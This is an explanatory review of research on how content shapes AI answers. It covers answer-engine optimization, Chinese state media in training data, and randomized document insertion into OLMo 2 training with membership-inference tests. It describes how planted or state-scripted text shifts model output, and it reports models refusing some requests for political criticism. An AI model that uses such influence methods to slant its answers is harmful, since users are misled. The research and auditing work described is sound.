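Unlike an outside auditor, a website owner knows exactly what changed on the site and when. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, studied their own company's site, glasp.co, which has hundreds of thousands of pages that summarise YouTube videos as questions and answers. In January 2026 the company began turning the titles of these pages into questions and rewriting the opening summaries as short answers. It also merged duplicate pages, removed some that attracted no interest, and added pages at addresses that AI crawlers had requested but that didn't exist.

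From January to May, visits from ChatGPT to the whole site grew 5.7-fold. ChatGPT itself was growing, so Watanabe and Nakayashiki used the rest of the site, which they had not optimized, as a comparison. Visits to the YouTube pages grew 6.1-fold and visits to the other pages grew 3.5-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates, 1.75, is far smaller than the headline figure. The table shows each group's visits indexed to 100 in January 2026, and the ratio of actual visits between the groups.

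| Month | YouTube pages | Other pages | Visits to YouTube pages ÷ visits to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 46.5 | 227.4 | 0.95 |
| October 2025 | 59.8 | 138.0 | 2.02 |
| December 2025 | 31.3 | 76.5 | 1.91 |
| January 2026 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.67 |
| March 2026 | 273.8 | 177.2 | 7.21 |
| May 2026 | 609.8 | 348.5 | 8.16 |

The 1.75 leaves out whatever happened between December and January, when the ratio more than doubled. It also ignores the fact that the ratio had been rising before the rewriting started. An interrupted time series deals with both problems by fitting a trend to the period before a change and another to the period after it, then measuring the jump between them. Watanabe and Nakayashiki applied it to 47 weeks of data:

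log Rₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − t₀)Dₜ + εₜ

Rₜ is the ratio in week t, t₀ is the first week of January, and Dₜ is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the jump, β₃ is the change in the trend, and εₜ is the unexplained remainder. Using the ratio removes the effect of anything that multiplies visits to both groups equally, such as a doubling of ChatGPT's users.

The ratio had been rising by 2.7% a week before January. It then jumped by a factor of 1.82 (95% interval 1.31 to 2.54), and the trend afterwards did not change detectably. Other versions of the analysis gave factors up to 2.27, so Watanabe and Nakayashiki report a range of about 1.8 to 2.3, which is a relative lift of 80% to 130%. Crediting the rewriting with all the growth in visits to those pages would have given 510%.

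To test whether such a jump might occur without the rewriting, the researchers repeated the analysis with placebo start dates in the second half of 2025, when no rewriting had happened. The largest placebo jump was 0.65 on the logarithmic scale, slightly bigger than the 0.60 estimated for the real start date. The resulting p-value is 0.16, so jumps of this size were not especially rare, and the researchers call their result suggestive rather than conclusive.

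The table gives another reason for doubt. Visits to the other pages fell by two thirds between July and December 2025, so these pages were not simply following ChatGPT's growth. Part of their 3.5-fold rise from January was a recovery from that fall, and in May they had only about 1.5 times as many visits as in the previous July. The method assumes that outside influences affect the YouTube pages and the other pages in the same proportion, but whatever caused the fall did not. The company also changed how it filtered out bots in mid-March, which altered what counted as a visit.

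Random assignment would have avoided most of these problems, and Watanabe and Nakayashiki recommend leaving a randomly chosen set of pages unchanged in the next round. The company would still have to watch for interference, since a rewritten page might receive visits that ChatGPT would otherwise have sent to an unchanged page on the same site.

Even a perfect estimate would measure visits rather than what ChatGPT told its users. A visit requires ChatGPT to show a link and the user to click it. A title phrased as a question might attract more clicks even if ChatGPT linked to the page no more often. ChatGPT might also link to glasp.co instead of another summary of the same video and still give the same answer. Visitor statistics also omit users who read a claim from the site in ChatGPT's answer but never click.

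### Why cited pages are a misleading sample

Many analyses of AI search look only at pages that an engine has cited, because those are the pages outsiders can see. Mehri and colleagues explain how this can create a false association. Suppose an engine cites a page either because it used the page to write the answer or because the answer is long and the engine adds extra links to long answers. Take 400 answers, 100 for each combination of page use (used or unused) and answer length (long or short). Suppose the page has no effect, and long answers name a certain product 60% of the time and short ones 20%.

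Across all 400 answers, the product appears 40% of the time whether or not the engine used the page. The rates differ among the 300 answers that display the page. When the engine used the page, half of these answers are long and half are short, so 40% name the product. When the engine displayed the page without using it, every answer is long, so 60% name the product. Comparing only these 300 answers therefore makes it seem that using the page lowers the product's chance of appearing by 20 percentage points, although it has no effect.

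Statisticians call this collider bias, because two causes (use of the page and the length of the answer) meet in one outcome, and the analyst has selected on that outcome. In the simple model that Mehri and colleagues work out, with normally distributed variables, an analysis that controls for whether the page is displayed estimates

β − γ/(1 + σ²)

where β is the true effect of using the page, γ is the effect of the answer's other features, and σ² is the amount of randomness in what the engine displays. If β is 0.3 and γ and σ² are both 1, the estimate is −0.2, so a helpful page seems harmful. More data doesn't reduce the bias, and less randomness in the display increases it. Mehri and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about how engines choose which sources to display, and have not shown how large the bias is in practice.

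The Pravda audits could have a related problem. If a chatbot accepts the false premise of a question and then looks for a page to support its answer, it may find only pro-Kremlin sites. Answers that link to Pravda would then be false more often than other answers, even though the chatbot made the false claim before it found the link.

Avoiding the bias would require a record of the pages that an engine read but did not cite. Mehri and colleagues planned a study using the "search results" field in Perplexity's API, which they thought was such a record. They dropped the plan when they noticed that the field matched the list of citations in every response. All 1,150 pages it listed across 77 responses were cited, as were all 741 pages that Gemini listed across 179 responses.

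Analysts also need to know who tried to change the answers. Mehri and colleagues simulated 37,808 observations of websites' citations. In some of them, a website had acted to raise its chance of being cited. Without data on which observations these were, the analysis never detected the effect, even at 20 percentage points. With that data, it detected a 5-point effect in 56% of simulations and a 20-point effect in all of them.

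Kumar (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, makes no causal claims from a much larger set of 102,025 real answers covering 102 brands, although he co-founded the company that collected the answers and sells advice on AI visibility. Globally known brands appeared in 73% of answers to questions that did not name them, and small brands in 11%, but Kumar points out that fame was not randomly assigned. The brands' visibility on ChatGPT also fell by about 1.3% with each round of questions. He treats this decline as what happens when a brand does nothing, because he believes few of the brands followed his company's advice. To test that advice, he proposes a trial that would pair similar brands and randomly assign each brand one of two recommendations. The trial would measure the gain over doing nothing only if one of the recommendations has no effect.

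## State-coordinated media in training data: the six studies in Nature

Counting links to the Pravda network could not reveal influence through training data. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for such influence from a much larger body of text, the news that governments write or select for publication. Their main case is China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department supplies scripts that newspapers print.

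State-coordinated media is not strictly planted content, because Waight and colleagues have no evidence that any government wrote it with chatbots in mind. Measuring its effect poses the same problem, however, because nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can train a second GPT or Claude without Chinese state media and compare the two. The researchers therefore ran six studies, each covering part of the path from the newspaper to the chatbot. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, they say that none of the six "individually could definitively prove our claim" but that together the studies make a compelling argument.

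### Finding the scripts in training data

The first study searched CulturaX, an open dataset of web text with 189.5 million documents in Chinese. The researchers compared each document with two collections, whose sizes appear in Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*: 530,694 newspaper articles traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the party's study app. As they explain in *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, they split every text into sequences of five words and calculated the cosine similarity of the results. If no sequence occurs twice in the same text, this is

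similarity = sequences in both texts ÷ √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

A document counted as a match if its similarity to any article in either collection was at least 0.2. To reach that threshold, two texts with 400 sequences each would have to share 80 of them, far more than they would share by chance.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned the party's plenary sessions, 24% matched. The researchers point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison probably exaggerates the imbalance in a finished model's training data, since some developers use Wikipedia again outside their web crawl, as the Olmo 3 team did in mid-training.

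According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked all those sites would still have about 88% of the matches. Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that newspapers, apps and ordinary websites keep recirculating official phrases until they no longer stand out as official. But the 1.64% figure measures shared wording, whatever the writer's attitude, so some matches may not be copies of news stories. A school's report on a political study session could quote the same speech as the newspapers did, and so could an essay attacking the speech.

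CulturaX also shows only what a developer could have used. Olmo 3's filters, for example, would have removed all of these documents because they are not in English.

The second study therefore tested whether commercial models had learned the phrases. The researchers used LASSO, a statistical method that picks out the most informative variables, to select 1,000 phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and asked it to continue. *Memorization Evidence* defines a phrase as memorised if the model's ending had a normalised edit distance below 0.4 from the real one. Edit distance is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. A model could therefore get up to seven characters wrong in a 20-character ending.

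The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and 10% of the state-media phrases. They did at least as well on these as on general web phrases. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, asserts that the rate would have been nearly zero if the models had not stored the phrases. That would be true of random sentences, but political slogans are formulaic, so a model trained on a few hundred party documents can probably complete some it has never seen. One could measure how often this happens by testing models on slogans coined after their training data ended, which they cannot have memorised.

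Even allowing for some guessing, the test makes it unlikely that OpenAI and Anthropic had filtered out all such language. The test doesn't show which pages the models learned the language from, and a model that can finish a slogan won't necessarily describe the government more favorably.

### Training one model on three kinds of Chinese text

The third study was the only one in which the researchers changed what a model learned. They used Llama 2 13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, and continued its pretraining, which means they trained the finished base model to predict the next token in additional documents. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that they chose Llama 2 because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media. The untreated model was therefore a good approximation of a model that had never been trained on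 such media. A model already trained on millions of these documents might have changed less after training on a few thousand more.

The researchers trained three versions of the model on different documents:

- news scripted by the state;
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date;
- random Chinese web text from CulturaX.

They then asked each version questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of a baseline Llama 2 that had received instruction training but no extra documents. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* defines the outcome as the share of questions on which the retrained model gave the more favourable answer. This win rate would be 50% if the extra documents made no difference.

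After retraining on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to almost 80% of the questions asked in Chinese. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state-controlled news and then general web text.

Llama 2 was trained mostly on English, so further training on almost any Chinese text might have changed its Chinese answers, perhaps by making them longer or more fluent, which a judge could mistake for warmth. Chinese writing about China may also be more favorable on average than English writing about China, regardless of who owns the newspapers. The web-text version went through the same training on general Chinese text, so it should show these effects too. Comparing the scripted version with the web-text version, rather than with the 50% mark, therefore isolates the effect of the scripts.

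An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the scripted version beats the baseline 80% of the time and the web-text version beats it 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors, gives each one a strength s and assumes that

chance that A beats B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

If the baseline has a strength of 1, the scripted version has a strength of 4 and the web-text version 1.5. The scripted version would then beat the web-text version 4/5.5, or 73%, of the time. Most of the apparent effect would remain, but it would shrink quickly if the web-text version had done better.

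The comparison is slightly conservative because random Chinese web text contains some state media. At a rate of 1.64%, a sample of 6,400 documents would include about 105 that match the state collections. Some of the web-text version's gain may therefore come from the material it is supposed to exclude.

The web-text version leaves another explanation open, since random web pages are rarely about politics. Any political news might have led the model to write more about Chinese leaders, and in the respectful style of a newspaper. The other state-controlled articles cover the same topics and dates as the scripted ones, but the government did not script them. If subject matter and news style explained the whole effect, the scripted and unscripted versions should have had equal effects. The scripted version had a larger one, so something about the scripts themselves must matter.

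The effect of the scripted articles could come from their content or from repetition. Many newspapers print the same script in nearly the same words, so a sample of scripted articles may contain the same passage several times, and models learn repeated text better. Comparing a set of distinct scripts with a set containing many copies of a few would help separate the two explanations.

A fourth version, trained on independent Chinese-language news about the same events, would also have been useful. If critical articles had made the answers less favourable, that would have shown that the model follows the attitude of its training text. The fourth version would also have shown how much of the gain from ordinary state-controlled news comes from state control, rather than from training on political news in Chinese.

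A win rate also measures only how often one answer is more favourable, not by how much. If training added one flattering adjective to every answer and changed nothing else, the retrained model could win every comparison. The researchers give an example of a larger change, in which the baseline model described China as an autocratic country, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy and used the phrase "people's democracy", as the party does. But this is a single answer, from a model trained on ten times as many scripted articles as the one in the headline result. Counting how many answers called China an autocracy before and after training would have measured the change in the conclusion itself.

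### What continued pretraining stands in for

Waight and colleagues ultimately want to know how a commercial model would answer if its original training data had not contained state-coordinated media. Continued pretraining is a much cheaper substitute for training such a model from scratch. It differs from training from scratch in several ways, most of which probably give each document more influence on the model.

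The extra documents came near the end of Llama 2's training, and the researchers advise caution because recently added text influences models more strongly. In a commercial model's pretraining, state media is mixed in with everything else, and the model may be trained on a lot of other text afterwards.

The concentration of state-scripted text also matters. Every document in the scripted version's extra training was state-scripted, compared with about one in 61 matching documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX. The scripted documents were not interspersed with critical articles about the same leader. Commercial developers also do much more post-training, which may weaken or strengthen a slant acquired earlier.

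However, 6,400 documents is far fewer than the 3.1 million matches in CulturaX. The total effect on a commercial model could therefore be smaller or larger than the effect on Llama 2, so the 80% can't be used to estimate the effect on GPT or Claude. A closer imitation of commercial training would mix scripted articles into ordinary Chinese text at a rate of 1.64%, continue training on other material afterwards, and give every version the same extensive post-training.

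Even that experiment would miss part of the effect of censorship. A government that controls the media prevents critical articles from being written as well as adding favourable ones. The experiment added articles, but it didn't remove the critical ones that a model would otherwise have been trained on, or restore those that Chinese journalists were never allowed to publish. Since the article's title refers to media control rather than state articles, the relevant counterfactual might be a Chinese web with a free press, for which there is no data.

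The experiment nevertheless shows that state-scripted news can move a model's answers in the government's favour, and that it moves them further than other Chinese text does. Searching a dataset cannot establish either effect.

### English as the control group

The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared answers across languages instead of using a control group. Most Chinese state media is in Chinese, and its effect on Llama 2 was stronger when they asked questions in Chinese than in English. If it has also influenced GPT and Claude, those models should give more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

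For this test, the researchers wrote 18 question templates, such as whether a named leader is a good leader. They filled in different leaders, countries and institutions to produce 828 questions about six countries. They asked the models each question in both languages and translated the answers so that a judge could compare them in one language.

Nine human annotators compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each answer came from. On questions about China, they rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. According to the DeepLearning.AI summary, the figure for other countries was 52.8%, which the researchers consider no different from chance.

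Other comparisons used language models as judges. Osmonbekov reports that the Chinese answer was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. In the main analysis, GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models, so each judge also rated its own answers. This makes the human ratings important, although they cover only GPT-3.5.

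Because invented questions may differ from those people ask, the researchers also took 822 political questions in Chinese from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o translate them into English. According to the DeepLearning.AI summary, the Chinese answer was more favourable nearly 75% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68% for GPT-4o. The gap therefore exists for real questions too, but the two models rank in the opposite order, so an auditor comparing their slant would reach a different conclusion from each set of questions.

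To see what the gap can and cannot identify, suppose we could score how favourable an answer is. Let b be the score a model would have without state-coordinated media and m the amount that such media adds, with a subscript for the language of the question. The difference between the Chinese and English scores is then

gap = (m_Chinese − m_English) + (b_Chinese − b_English)

The researchers are interested in m_Chinese. The gap equals m_Chinese only if state media has no effect on English answers and answers in the two languages would otherwise have been equally favourable. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly.

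State media can affect English answers because models carry what they learn in one language into another. The Llama 2 experiment found this spillover, and it was strongest for languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. The gap between answers in the two languages is therefore smaller than the true effect. In an extreme case, a model could repeat official positions equally often in both languages and show no gap.

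The second condition is more troublesome because it can create a gap without any influence from state media. Much of the Chinese text about China is written by people who live there, while much of the English text is written by foreigners. People often describe their own country more sympathetically than outsiders do, even when nobody tells them what to write. A word and its translation may also differ in meaning. In Chinese political writing, the usual word for "democracy" often appears in descriptions of the existing system, so a model may apply it to China more readily. A model might also infer from the language where the user lives and give an answer likely to please them.

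The questions about other countries rule out some of these explanations. If Chinese answers were just more polite than English ones, they would have been more favourable to every country. But these questions can't rule out a difference that concerns only China, such as ordinary patriotism. Waight and colleagues also found that Chinese answers were more favourable to Russia and North Korea. That is consistent with the influence of state media that is friendly to both governments, though independent Chinese writers might share some of those sympathies.

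Post-training is another possible cause. Osmonbekov describes tests in which the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, asked ten commercial models for political criticism of leaders in different countries. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% about freer ones. In nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's refusals concerning Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning referred to criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. A model that has learned to be careful about such laws might also soften its answers in the local language, even without any state propaganda in its training data. The Board did not test this explanation for the language gap, but learned caution and propaganda in the training data could easily produce similar answers.

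### Thirty-seven countries

If government control of the media causes the gap, the gap should be larger where that control is tighter. The sixth study tested this in 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language, so that text in the language was more likely to reflect one country's media. Spanish would not qualify because its speakers live under many governments. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models 6,051 questions in English and the local languages, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

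In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than the English ones. The DeepLearning.AI summary reports that Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer was more favourable 75% of the time in countries whose press situation the index rates "very serious" and 54% of the time in those it rates "good". In some countries with a free press, the local answers were slightly less favourable than the English ones.

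This makes some explanations of the Chinese result less plausible. Patriotism alone, for example, would not explain why the gap depends on press freedom, since it also exists in countries with a free press. But countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in wealth, education and the amount of text they put online. A model trained on little Turkmen text may give vague answers in that language, and a vague answer about a repressive government will often seem more favorable than a detailed one.

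The outcome also depends as much on the English answers as on the local ones. A model could describe every government neutrally in that country's language, while its English answers were neutral about Norway and scathing about Turkmenistan. The local answer would then win half of the comparisons for Norway and nearly all of those for Turkmenistan, although no local answer flattered the government. Scoring the local answers on a common scale across countries, without comparing them with English, would show whether they become more favourable as press freedom declines. The researchers describe their result as correlational.

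### The same audits on newer models

The *Nature* article spent almost a year and a half in peer review, and by the time it appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic had retired essentially all the models it tested. The researchers therefore published new results on a companion website. *Model Audit* repeats the comparison between Chinese and English with nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Six models from different developers judged the answers, which reduces concern about models judging themselves.

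The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro illustrates how spillover, or anything else that affects both languages, can hide a slant. Its English answers about China were already strongly favourable to the government, so its Chinese answer was the more favourable one in only 59% of comparisons, which could make the model look nearly neutral. *Cross-Model Audit* also compared different models' answers in the same language and put all the results on one Bradley–Terry scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of giving the more favourable answer about China were about 40 times those of the average model, which means its answer would be the more favourable one in roughly 98% of comparisons with an average model.

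This comparison avoids using English as the control, but the average model is not an untreated control either, because the other models were probably trained on Chinese state media too. The ranking also doesn't show how DeepSeek's slant arose. The company is subject to Chinese law, so after pretraining it may have trained the model to give official answers.

The new audits also treat refusals differently. The original study sent refusals to the judge like any other answer, and they usually lost. The new audits dropped every question that a model had refused in either language, which removed 22.5% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting refusals mixes reluctance to answer with favourability, while dropping the refused questions removes different ones for each model, and probably the most sensitive ones. Reporting the results both ways would show how much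 the choice affects them.

Good Authority's article also presents results for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries (the original 37 and China). The model's answers in the local language again favoured those in power more where the media were less free. According to *Cross-National Audit*, GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5% of the questions in this part, so dropping refusals can't have changed its results much. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of them.

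Newer models also completed more of the state-media phrases, but part of that increase may come from changes in the test. The researchers let the newer models write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones, and looked for the best match anywhere in the text, so longer outputs had more chances of a match. They also told the newer models, but not the older ones, to continue the phrase without commenting on it. Comparing state-media phrases with general web phrases within each model is more reliable, because both kinds went through the same procedure.

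Repeating the audits shows that the language gap extends beyond a few old models. This doesn't make state media a more likely cause, because ordinary differences between Chinese and English text have also persisted.

### Combining six imperfect designs

Several weak studies can support a conclusion better than any one of them if their weaknesses differ. Suppose each of three studies has a 20% chance of pointing to an effect that does not exist. The chance that all three do so is 0.2³, or 0.8%, if their errors are independent, but still 20% if all three would fail for the same reason.

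The first three studies complement one another. The memorisation test makes it unlikely that developers filtered all state media out of their training data. The Llama 2 experiment shows that training on scripted news can change a model's answers, which memorisation alone does not establish. Because that experiment used an old, small model and an unusually high concentration of scripted news, the researchers also needed evidence from commercial models.

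That evidence comes from the two audits in Chinese and English and the comparison of 37 countries, all of which rely on comparing languages. Using real users' questions addresses the objection that the researchers' own questions were unusual, and including other countries addresses the objection that China is a special case. Neither addresses the possibility that people writing in different languages would describe a government differently even without state-coordinated media. The three results therefore shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

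The studies make it likely that state-coordinated media has made some commercial models' answers more favourable to the Chinese government. The material is available, the models seem to have learned some of it, and it had this effect when researchers added it to a model's training. It is unknown how much of the gap between Chinese and English this media explains. It could account for most of the difference between the 75.3% result and an even split, or only a small part of it.

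Some coverage went further than this. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, tells readers to expect their chatbot to "parrot propaganda". The researchers mainly measured how favourable the answers were, rather than whether they repeated false claims. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports on a test by NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

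The two findings are compatible because a chatbot can correctly reject an invented story about a foreign government and still describe China's political system more warmly in Chinese than in English. Fact-checking would catch a repeated falsehood, but not a change in which achievements an answer mentions or how much criticism it leaves out.

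## Random insertion of documents into an official training run

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of inserted documents under much more ordinary conditions than the Llama 2 experiment, which used state-scripted news in a concentration that no commercial developer would use. The researchers, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, repeated one stage of the official training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and replaced a tiny part of the data with their own documents. They chose which documents to insert by coin flip. The Allen Institute had already released the model that this stage produced without the inserted documents, so the researchers could use it as an untreated comparison.

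Randomly inserting documents into an official training run is the closest training-side counterpart to an advertising lift study. The main difference is that it measures how well the model predicts a document's text rather than what the model tells users.

### Two runs on almost the same data

Banaei and colleagues inserted the documents during mid-training, a stage of 50 billion tokens that followed about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. The data come in chunks of 4,096 tokens, and a number called the seed fixes their order. Because the institute publishes its data, seeds and starting model, they could give their own run the same chunks in the same order. They replaced 24,081 of the 12.2 million chunks, or about one in 500. The inserted text made up 0.135% of all tokens.

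Most of the inserted documents were scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages, and posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. To make sure the main documents were new to the model, the researchers searched all of its earlier training data and the rest of the mid-training data for shared passages of at least 40 words. They replaced 156 candidates that failed this check.

They then sorted the documents into 7,814 pairs. The two documents in each pair came from the same source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict beforehand. A coin flip determined which one was inserted. The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the document was new to the model and was inserted once. Other pairs tested repeated copies, edited versions of pages the model had already seen, and synthetic text.

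### Log-likelihood per token

A language model assigns each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. The log-likelihood per token is the average of the natural logarithms of those probabilities, measured in nats. For a text of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, and the average is about −1.5. The closer the average is to zero, the better the model predicts the text.

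Banaei and colleagues define a document's gain as its log-likelihood per token in the treated model minus its log-likelihood per token in the institute's model. The effect of insertion is the average difference in gain within pairs:

effect = average of (gain of inserted document − gain of held-out partner)

The effect was +0.0221 nats per token, with a 95% interval from 0.0212 to 0.0229. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Because coin flips decided which document in each pair was inserted, the researchers could test the result by randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference. They did this 100,000 times and never got an average as large as the observed one.

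The effect is certain but small. An increase of 0.0221 nats multiplies a token's probability by e^0.0221, or about 1.022, so a token that had a 10% chance now has a 10.2% chance.

### Gains for papers that neither model had read

Subtracting the partner's gain is necessary because the held-out documents gained too, even though neither model had trained on them and the two runs differ only in the inserted documents. The last column of this table is the sum of the two before it.

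| Source | Tokens inserted | Gain of held-out documents | Extra gain from insertion | Gain of inserted documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 60.8 million | +0.042 | +0.023 | +0.065 |
| New Wikipedia pages | 1.6 million | +0.011 | +0.018 | +0.029 |
| Stack Exchange posts | 0.8 million | +0.007 | +0.025 | +0.032 |

Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token, more than the 0.0232 that insertion added. Simply comparing the treated model with the control would have put the effect of insertion on arXiv papers at 0.065, almost three times its real size. The effect was slightly larger for Stack Exchange posts than for arXiv papers, but this comparison would have made it look about twice as large for the papers.

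Banaei and colleagues call these gains spillover. The treated model probably improved because it read thousands of other arXiv papers, which made it better at predicting arXiv papers in general. Some of the gain may come from differences in the training setup, since the researchers used 16 processors with somewhat different software settings, while the institute had used 256. The researchers think the data matter more, because the largest gain was in the source that supplied 90% of the inserted text. Among the smaller sources, however, the gains did not follow the amount of text. Repeating the unaltered stage on the researchers' own machines would have separated the two causes, but it would have required another training run.

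Spillover is a form of interference, and subtracting the partner's gain removes it on average. This is right for estimating the effect of one document but wrong for estimating the effect of a whole campaign, which includes the spillover. For a government that publishes thousands of similar articles, spillover may be the more valuable part of the effect, because it makes the model better at producing text like those articles. Measuring it would require choosing whole subjects at random and inserting documents only on those.

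The same problem arises when the inserted text is a single passage. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small models from scratch, four for each of eight seeds. One model in each group of four was trained on unaltered data. For each of the other three, they replaced one of the 256 rows in a single batch with a row containing a 194-token passage. One passage was about a real person, Jimmie Nicol, another was about an invented person, Gizmo Harrington, and the third was random keyboard characters. The four models were bit-for-bit identical until that batch.

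By the end of training, the largest difference Speck and Shepard found between a treated model and its untreated twin was 0.0522 nats, on a passage the treated model was not trained on. They attribute it to drift shared by all the models with inserted text. To cancel the drift, they compared, for each passage, the model trained on text about Nicol with the one trained on text about Harrington. For comparison, an auditor therefore needs documents that were not inserted as well as an untreated model.

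### One document or a collection

Suppose an auditor suspects that a developer trained a model on a particular planted article. Trying to determine this from the model's behaviour is called membership inference. The usual method computes a score for the article and compares it with a threshold, so the auditor has to know how often articles that were not in the training data would also pass.

Banaei and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of the held-out documents passed, and only 3.8% of the inserted documents did. A better score, which allows for the noise in each document, raised the second figure to 8.8%. Both results use the institute's untreated model as the reference, which no auditor of a commercial system would have.

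A detection rate of 3.8% is even less useful when few of the candidates were in the training data. If 200 of 100,000 candidate documents were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about eight of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Short, formulaic text is easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each source, the basic score detected 52% of the Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of the full-length arXiv papers.

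The verdict on collections is much stronger. Across pairs, the difference in gain has a standard deviation of 0.0309, so the average effect is 0.71 standard deviations. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists), the number of pairs needed is about

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

or 13 pairs. A publisher who could supply 13 matched pairs would therefore have a good chance of showing that a developer had trained on the published half, without being able to prove it for any single document.

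The test depends on having a close reference model. It needs 14 pairs when the reference is another official run, which used the same data in a different order, and 87 when the reference is the model before mid-training. Without a reference, the best score the researchers tried ranked a random inserted document above a random held-out one 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

It also depends on the held-out documents being comparable. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that neither model had seen with held-out Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A larger collection would not help, because the spillover does not average out.

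Most benchmarks for membership inference assemble the comparison group after training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) does this unusually carefully, with filtered and matched documents for three stages of OLMo 2's training. Banaei and colleagues point out that it matches documents on quality, date and vocabulary, but not on how hard they are to predict. Of two popular scores, the one that did better on *OLMo-Detect* did worse on the coin-flip pairs. This suggests, though not conclusively, that even careful matching can favour the wrong method.

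Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no such comparison can settle an accusation against a commercial developer, because an outsider cannot find out how the model would behave if it had not trained on the text. Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts does not work either. Even if J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne, a model that had never trained on the books would still predict the Harry Potter version better, because reviews, encyclopedias and fan sites all use that name.

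This objection applies to an audit of planted content only if the auditor wants to know whether the developer used a particular page. A randomly drawn name is still a good way to measure the total effect of publishing the page, which includes the effect of the reviews and fan sites.

To prove that a developer used a page, Zhang and colleagues recommend a random canary, a meaningless string that the publisher draws by lot and hides in the page's code. Nobody will quote it, so it should not affect other text. The publisher later ranks all the strings that could have come up by how probable the model finds them. If the developer did not train on the page, the chance that the real string is among the top k is at most

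k ÷ number of possible strings

A random nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so its chance of ranking in the top 1,000 by coincidence is at most one in a million. Developers can run a similar test by inserting some random strings and withholding others. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) relates this method to membership inference.

Liu and colleagues used markers in their invented articles for a similar purpose. They chose the markers by judgement, so the chance of a coincidence was small but not known exactly. However, filters may remove canaries, testing for them requires the model's probabilities, and a model that has memorised a string of digits may not have learned anything else from the page.

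### Repetition and forgetting

The effect on arXiv papers grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. It was 0.0232 nats per token for one copy, 0.0396 for two, 0.1593 for eight and 0.7258 for 32. With eight copies, the test detected 79% of inserted papers at a 1% false-positive rate, although that threshold depends on a single held-out paper. Removing duplicates, as the Olmo 3 team did, would prevent much of this effect for exact copies.

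Banaei and colleagues examined 24 copies of the model saved during the run and found that it had forgotten a great deal. The results at the end of the stage did not reveal this, because papers and pages inserted early showed about the same effect as those inserted late.

| When the document went in | Peak effect | Share left at the end | Effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
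| After update 20,000 (of 23,852) | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

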